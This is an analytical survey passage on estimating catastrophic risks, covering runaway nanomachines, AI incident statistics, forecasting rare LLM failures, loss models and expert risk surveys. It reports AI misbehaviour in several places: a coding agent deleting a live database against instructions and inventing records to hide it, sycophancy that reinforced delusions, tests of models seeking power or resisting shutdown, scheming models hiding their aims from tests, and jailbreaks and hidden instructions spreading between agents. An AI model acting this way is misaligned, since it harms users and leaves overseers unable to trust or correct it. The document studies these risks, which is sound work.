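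### Physical limits on runaway nanomachines

Molecular manufacturing would use arrays of tiny machines to guide reactive molecules into place and build products with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), he pointed out that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices. Ordinary nanotechnology products don't copy themselves, so the argument below doesn't apply to them.

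Drexler warned in a 1986 book that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast such machines could consume all living matter.

Freitas estimates that the simplest replicator able to eat many kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying time were the only limit, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Machines released in one place and drifting at 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to reach the whole world, but releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut the travel time to 40 minutes.

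Scarce materials would slow replicators further. Existing designs need more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, though other designs might need less. Energy is less of an obstacle, because replicators could burn some of the material they consumed. Plants on land hold roughly ten times as much chemical energy per square metre as sunlight delivers on a sunny day.

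The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators would release 100 megajoules of heat, and calculates that they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

The 20 months look too long by Freitas's own figures. They imply about $5\times10^{23}$ joules of waste heat, but the paper estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about $10^{23}$ joules, which would take about four months at the same rate of warming. Hal Finney, whom Lorrey (2000) quotes in a mailing-list discussion, objected that the slow scenario makes little sense because the goo would eventually be detected anyway.

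The heat limit also depends on how efficient the machines are. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, but the possibility means that the limit applies to a type of machine, not to every machine that physics allows.

Heat also restricts only the last part of the growth. In one of Freitas's cases, it starts to slow the replicators when they weigh 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 percent of all living matter. They would need another seven months to consume the rest, but could do great local damage before then. The calculation is therefore much more informative about the destruction of the whole biosphere than about smaller disasters.

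Some other scenarios give less warning. Solar-powered replicators that lived on gases in the air could block all sunlight in about two days. Instruments available in 2000 could detect a 1 percent dimming, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators much sooner. Freitas proposes removing them with fine nets carried by other nanomachines, launched from a million sites. This defence would have to be in place beforehand and would require technology about as advanced as the replicators.

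Freitas recommended satellite monitoring, research on defences and an immediate moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* opposes a wider ban on molecular nanotechnology, arguing that it would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a worldwide shield of nanomachines would itself be dangerous. Those who warn about mirror life reach a different policy conclusion from Freitas and Merkle largely because they don't believe a defence could keep up.

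### Factories, weapons and feasibility

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought molecular manufacturing needed free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that small machines fixed inside a factory could do the work. The factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But the machines couldn't move around, feed on natural materials or evolve. Outside the factory, they would stop working.

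This greatly weakens the argument that a grey goo disaster could happen by accident. A useful factory doesn't need the abilities that would make a replicator dangerous, and Freitas thought they were highly unlikely to arise by accident. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and offer little reward. They worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build and more attractive to governments.

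Rapid arms production could make wars larger even if no machine got out of control. Drexler calculated that a molecular factory might make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds. If a one-kilogram factory kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a million tonnes in a little over eight hours. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, building a million tonnes would use about as much energy as the world's electricity output over eight hours, so power supplies would limit the growth long before then. But even much slower production could unsettle a military balance if one side expected to fall behind within weeks.

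Nobody has shown that such factories are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms reliably. Drexler replied that the designs guide reactive molecules and don't need a finger for each atom, and that enzymes already build complex molecules. Enzymes prove that molecular machines can work, but they operate in water and make a much narrower range of materials than the proposed factories would. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of these systems.

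As of 2026, no publicly known system can build a wide range of products atom by atom, let alone copy itself. Researchers have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but recent work still focuses on individual steps, such as adding or removing atoms at chosen places.

### What such calculations can bound

The evidence is stronger for synthetic biology than for nanotechnology because natural replicators exist. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and diseases have killed most of a population. Bacteria also face natural limits, since they need suitable food and temperatures and have many predators. Mirror life would escape some of these limits, but probably not all. For nanomachines, the evidence about both replication and its limits comes from design studies.

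Physical calculations are most useful when a danger depends on a quantity that physicists understand well. During the Second World War, Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether such a reaction would sustain itself did not depend on anyone's behaviour. Robert Oppenheimer had others check the work. According to *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, they concluded in their report, LA-602, that Teller was wrong, but still called further study "highly desirable".

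Freitas's heat calculation is partly of this kind. It sets an upper limit on how quickly a certain type of machine could consume the biosphere, although the gap between four and 20 months shows how easily even a careful calculation can go wrong. It doesn't estimate the chance that anyone builds the machine, or how soon others would respond.

The size of the risk depends on those unknowns. In the containment example, with one release every ten years, a millionfold disaster would occur about once in 210,000 years if containment took two weeks on average, and about once in 4.5 billion years if it took one week. A forecaster could not determine which average to use by studying the replicator alone.

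## Artificial intelligence: incidents, tests and loss models

Unlike mirror life and nanomachines, AI systems are already in wide use, and there is a short record of uses that went wrong. Developers can also test a model many thousands of times before releasing it. None of the failures so far has been a global catastrophe, so this evidence helps estimate the risk of one only if small failures reveal something about much larger ones.

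### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, studied the record of AI incidents from an insurer's point of view. Their main subject is AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. They built an incident index from press reports, lawsuits, and the abuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and a usage index from user numbers, message volumes and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose nearly fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

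The direction of this change is fairly secure, since the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data series. The 80 percent figure is much less secure because it rests on three yearly values and on an incident index that mixes real harms with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped in time. Companies that look harder for abuse also report more of it. When Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of messages its users sent, the ratio fell by only about an eighth from 2024 to 2025.

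The worst AI incidents seem to be getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by its AI search feature had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions.

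The largest loss can rise without the tail becoming fatter, because more incidents mean more chances of a large one. If severity followed a fixed power law with exponent 0.7, a fourfold increase in incidents would raise the typical largest loss about sevenfold. The increase from one airline refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than that, but these are selected examples, and the larger figure is a claim in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues fit no curve to the losses and conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the largest risks.

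### Cyber losses, the nearest class with data

Cyber incidents resemble AI incidents in that one software flaw can affect many organisations, and researchers have measured the tail of cyber losses. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach and found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical total number of identities lost by about 2.7, even if breaches occur at a steady rate.

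Their explanation resembles the one Nesti and colleagues gave for blackouts, and it does not require a cascade. A few organisations are much larger than the rest, and the largest possible breach grows roughly as an organisation's size to the power of 1.3. If sizes follow a power law with exponent 1, as Zipf's law implies, the losses should have an exponent of 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within the margin of error.

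Cyber losses look similar when measured in money rather than identities. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds tail exponents below 1 in most business sectors.

If AI losses had a tail exponent of 0.7, the fall in incidents per use would offer little protection against extreme losses. Making every incident ten times as costly would multiply the chance of exceeding any given large loss by $10^{0.7}$, or about 5, which would cancel out an 80 percent fall in the incident rate.

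Whether AI losses have such an exponent is unknown, and more data may not settle it. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fits a single curve to the damages in cyber complaints, on the grounds that their statistical properties were stable over time. Every entry above €40,000, the top 1.8 percent, could also be checked by hand. AI agents are changing too quickly for the same approach. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a curve fitted to last year's incidents describes systems that companies have already replaced.

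### When copies fail together

According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80 percent of AI deployments. A defect in one provider's model can therefore appear in thousands of businesses at once. Employees' mistakes are less likely to coincide, because no single update changes how all of them work. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions.

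A standard formula shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose $n$ copies of a model each have the same chance of failing in a given month, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. The share of copies that fail then varies as much from month to month as it would among

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

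independent copies. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million copies are as unpredictable as 100 independent ones, and adding another million makes almost no difference. An insurer who counted them as a million separate risks would hold far too little money in reserve.

Correlation alone doesn't produce a power law. If three providers share more than 80 percent of deployments, the largest has more than a quarter of them. One bad update from that provider could affect all of its deployments, while nearly every other failure affects only one. Such an event would be closer to a dragon king, an outlier that doesn't fit the distribution of smaller events, than to the tail of a smooth distribution.

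Several things limit the damage from a shared defect. Each provider runs several model families with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a second provider ready, and providers can correct a flaw quickly. Backups are less useful against weaknesses that all current models share. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat many models' safeguards and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from either.

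A shared change in models' abilities may matter as much as a shared defect. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave defenders access first, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Attackers with the same ability would have raised the risk for everyone using that software at once.

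Agents can also influence one another. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined a single attack. In an earlier, harmless case in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, and the character became easier to bring out. Branching models describe this kind of amplification, but nobody has measured how many further failures each failure causes among AI agents. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

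### Testing for failures too rare to see

Developers can test a model for failures before release, but tests use far fewer prompts than deployments do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of including no such prompts, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred.

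Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed once in a million tries. They estimate this probability, $p$, for every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of writing a specific harmful text. They then convert it to a score

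$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as the prompt becomes more dangerous. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ becomes roughly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the most dangerous prompt by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The factor is then two-thirds, which gives the following forecast for larger numbers of prompts.

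| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2 percent | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7 percent | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5 percent | forecast |

A harmful answer can also become likely across many prompts that each carry little risk. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

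#### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried the method on that company's models. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

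The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a lognormal curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and the lognormal method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method that used only the highest scores.

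The researchers also tested whether different standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a medical assistant, would lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. When no instruction in the test had produced the bad choice, their forecast of how often one would was off by a factor of about 11 on average. The lognormal forecast was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

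The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers break this assumption whenever they adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but real deployments may be millions of times its size.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail on ordinary data too. They used real prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

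They trace such errors partly to tails that curve instead of following a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of prompt that the test happens to leave out. To study the second problem, they told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32 percent of the prompts specially optimised attacks. About 87 percent of 44-prompt tests contain no such attack, so the line fitted to them describes only the milder prompts, however well it fits. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one attack.

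Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password task, this cut the average squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts about threefold. But a predictable model isn't necessarily safe. When they trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

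All these forecasts concern how likely a failure is. The risk of catastrophe also depends on how much damage the failure does, and therefore on what the system controls and how quickly people can stop it.

### A formal model of sudden jumps

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect the two mathematically. The model describes an AI system by one number, $x$, which might measure how far its behaviour has departed from what people want. The value of $x$ depends on a second number, $\alpha$. Perrier suggests that $\alpha$ could represent computing power, autonomy or the strength of an attack, but does not settle on one. The system stays near a safe state and causes no loss until $\alpha$ passes a threshold, $\alpha_c$. It then jumps to a new state, where the loss $Y$ grows with $x$.

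Perrier's theorem equates the chance of a loss above $y$ with the chance that $\alpha$ exceeds the threshold by some margin, and assumes that this margin shrinks to zero as $y$ grows. The chance of a loss above $y$ would then approach the chance that $\alpha$ exceeds the threshold by any amount. This can't be right for finite losses, because the chance of exceeding $y$ must fall towards zero as $y$ grows.

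A corrected version does produce a fat tail. The proof assumes that $x$ becomes infinite as $\alpha$ approaches the threshold from above. Suppose that $x=(\alpha-\alpha_c)^{-m}$ and that the loss is $x^p$. The largest losses then occur when $\alpha$ has only just crossed the threshold, and if its probability density there is $f$, for large $y$

$$P(Y>y) \approx f\,y^{-1/(mp)}$$

This is a power law with exponent $1/(mp)$, even if $\alpha$ has a thin tail. If $m$ and $p$ are both 1, the exponent is 1.

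The paper's own example doesn't behave this way. It uses the potential $x^3-\alpha x$, a kind of energy landscape in which the system settles at a low point. That point is at $x=\sqrt{\alpha/3}$, which rises gradually from zero as $\alpha$ increases from zero, without jumping to a large value. When $\alpha$ is negative, there is no low point and so no safe state. Large losses require $\alpha$ to be far above the threshold, so their tail depends on the tail of $\alpha$. For instance, if the loss is proportional to $x^2$, an exponential distribution for $\alpha$ gives an exponential distribution of losses.

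So a threshold can create a fat tail only if the damage grows without limit near it. For AI systems this is an assumption, and Perrier offers no data to support it. No one has identified a single measurable quantity that controls whether a real system stays safe.

### Scenarios with a price

Incident records, tests and equations all require someone to have thought of the danger. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose writing detailed scenarios to move events from the third group to the second, and asking insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost.

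The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing to the north-east. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is detailed enough for an insurer to look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

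One loss model treats each kind of catastrophe as a series of random events that occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year and cost $\xi$ each on average. The expected yearly loss from each kind is $\lambda\xi$, and the total is the sum over all kinds. If an analyst relies on past events and has only a probability $\pi$ of noticing a catastrophe that has so far only been imagined, they will underestimate its expected yearly loss by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$ on average. For example, a catastrophe that would cost $50 billion and happen once a century adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss, and an analyst with a 20 percent chance of noticing it would miss $400 million of that on average.

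This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the unimaginative analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, which they assume are right on average. They acknowledge that nobody can check those estimates until the catastrophe happens. Neither calculation includes events that nobody has imagined.

The model is also poorly suited to fat-tailed losses. Its formulas require losses to have a finite mean and variance, and the paper also assumes that a moment-generating function describes them. Such a function, as usually defined, requires a thin tail. If AI losses resembled cyber losses, with a tail exponent below 1, an underwriter's estimate of $\xi$ would depend mainly on the largest loss they considered possible.

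#### Why writers and underwriters should be separate

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another, the underwriters, to estimate how likely they are. A good scenario writer looks for ways things could go terribly wrong, and may come to find the scenario more plausible than it is. An exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban a useful technology. Underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario can give it a very low probability. In the model, the separation helps if underwriters become sufficiently more sceptical as scenarios become more extreme, which is again an assumption.

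A detailed scenario helps underwriters estimate the cost of an attack, but each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. An explosion on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, and the classes must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice.

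Independence also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But Trout and colleagues also report that insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. Those insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants.

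### Whether catastrophe lies on the incident curve

A disagreement about what an AI catastrophe would be underlies all this work. One view is that it would be at the far end of the distribution of incidents, so better records and extrapolation will eventually show how likely it is. Another view is that it would be a separate kind of event, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control, and that small incidents would give little or no warning of it.

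Some dangers fit the first view well. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals would be a larger version of attacks that already happen, and a faulty update could affect one business or a million. Some small incidents have also had features of a loss of control. Replit's coding agent, told to change nothing, deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records to hide what it had done. Counting such cases is useful if disasters grow out of behaviour like this.

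The second view is strongest for a system that behaves well because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a scheming model, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, would also hide any sign of when it might act. They use this to defend their assumption that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate. But a model that waits for a good opportunity should become more likely to act as its abilities grow, so the rate would rise, and a record without catastrophes would be even less reassuring.

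A test without failures is strong evidence that random failures are rare, but weak evidence that a model is not scheming. If failures are random and the test resembles real use, a million prompts without a failure imply, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in a million. But if there is a 1 percent chance that a model is scheming, and a scheming model would pass the test 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 0.95 percent. A larger test of the same kind would hardly help, because a scheming model that behaves well on one prompt would probably behave well on the next for the same reason.

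But hiding perfectly is difficult, and less capable models may try and fail. The first view would gain support if researchers found a steady progression from minor deception to more serious attempts, with frequency falling smoothly as severity rose. It would lose support if dangerous behaviour appeared suddenly in models that had passed every milder test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict its behaviour on the rare ones.

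Trout and colleagues draw on both views. They expect insurance for ordinary AI products to be the "proving ground" for insuring the developers' largest risks, but they put loss of control among the dangers above $50 billion that private insurers can't cover. This combination is reasonable, since both kinds of catastrophe could exist. For rare events their probabilities nearly add:

$$P(X>x) \approx P_{\text{incidents}}(X>x) + P_{\text{separate}}(X>x)$$

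A good fit to the incident record would give an estimate of the first term. This would be a minimum for the total risk, which could be much higher if the second term is large. There are no events from which to calculate the second term, so estimates of it rely mostly on expert judgement.

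## Expert forecasts of catastrophe

There is no record of AI systems escaping human control, or of most other global catastrophes, so researchers often ask people to estimate the probabilities. In an early survey, participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave their best guesses of the probability of disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

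| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

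The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

These medians imply tails of very different shapes. For natural pandemics, the chance of extinction is a hundredth of the chance of a billion deaths, but for AI the two chances are equal. Medians can hide differences between individuals, but many respondents apparently thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, a pattern closer to a dragon king than to a power law.

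### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

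According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't converge.

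The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

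| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' medians for 2050 and 2100 are close to the new panel's medians for slow AI progress, and the 2022 experts' medians for those years are close to the panel's for rapid progress. Part of the earlier disagreement may therefore have been about how fast AI would improve.

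The 2026 experts expect a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some panel members argued that it is difficult to divide the risk this way because AI will play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe. Cooke objects to tables of risks by cause for a similar reason. If AI-powered misinformation helped radicalise terrorists who then released engineered diseases, and governments responded badly, it would be arbitrary to count the deaths under any one cause.

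The panel also gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If a single power law for deaths fit both this forecast and the 1 to 5 percent for a catastrophe by 2050, its exponent would be only 0.2 to 0.3, a much fatter tail than for wars. A likelier explanation is that many of the experts see a catastrophe as a different kind of event from smaller incidents.

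### Epidemics caused by people

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

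If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far smaller than a global catastrophe. On the curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to past epidemics, roughly one in a hundred epidemics that reach 100,000 deaths would go on to kill a billion people. Applied to the 0.3 percent annual chance, that would give about a 1 in 30,000 chance per year of a billion deaths, but an engineered disease might not follow the same curve.

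In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The forecasters then learned that AI models had not measurably helped novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell to 0.2 percent.

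### Combining forecasts that differ a millionfold

Answers about extinction vary even more. In the 2022 tournament, seven people put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at zero. The middle 90 percent of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

Because expert forecasts vary so widely, the combined forecast depends heavily on how they are averaged. Suppose one person puts a risk at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.0001 percent. The arithmetic mean, half their sum, is about 0.5 percent. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.01 percent, about 50 times lower.

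Forecasters often combine probability estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). When the probabilities are small, the result is nearly the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, pooled six estimates of the risk from AI that ranged from 1 to 40 percent and got 9.7 percent. Their arithmetic mean is 17.3 percent.

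One argument for the geometric rule is that it uses the information in very low forecasts. If one person says 10 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent whether a well-informed colleague says one in 1,000 or one in a trillion. The geometric rule also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone agrees that a discovery doubles the odds, the result is the same whether they double their own odds before combining them or double the combined odds afterwards.

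The geometric rule has also done better than the arithmetic mean in practice, giving more accurate forecasts on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But the forecasts in that test ran only from 1 to 99 percent, so the result is little evidence of which rule is better for risks of one in a million.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. Averaging this way is right if one forecaster has a sound model, the others add no information, and nobody knows which forecaster is which. It also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives a different one a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third, while the geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5 percent, for a total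 of about 97 percent.

Each rule is vulnerable to a different kind of bad forecast. In the discussion of that essay, a commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in 10. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. With the geometric rule, a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero, however many people disagree.

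How to average the forecasts should depend on why the forecasters disagree. If they have similar models and their answers differ because of noise, the geometric mean is reasonable. If they have rival theories, only one of which can be right, a weighted arithmetic mean is better, as it was for the rival curves for war deaths. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be between rival theories.

Most surveys report the median, which doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent.

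### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

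Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The superforecasters' larger errors about AI are a reason to doubt their very low estimates of AI risk. But among all participants, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, so the results don't show which side to trust.

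In biology, forecasters seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for superforecasters.

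Skill at forecasting common events may carry over to some uncommon ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But atrocities happen often enough for researchers to check the forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

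Very low probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a one-in-1,000 chance, and another gives each a one-in-10,000 chance. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

### Who answers, and how researchers ask

Survey results also depend on who chooses to take part. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent before the event and attributes the gap between the two groups partly to self-selection. At a February 2026 meeting on existential security, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who think a risk is large are more likely to work on it or attend events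 about it, so a survey of specialists can overstate the concern in the wider field.

The wording of the question can matter even more. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

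titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one has in mind. The tournament's participants may have done the same, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in their briefing material were 5 percent.

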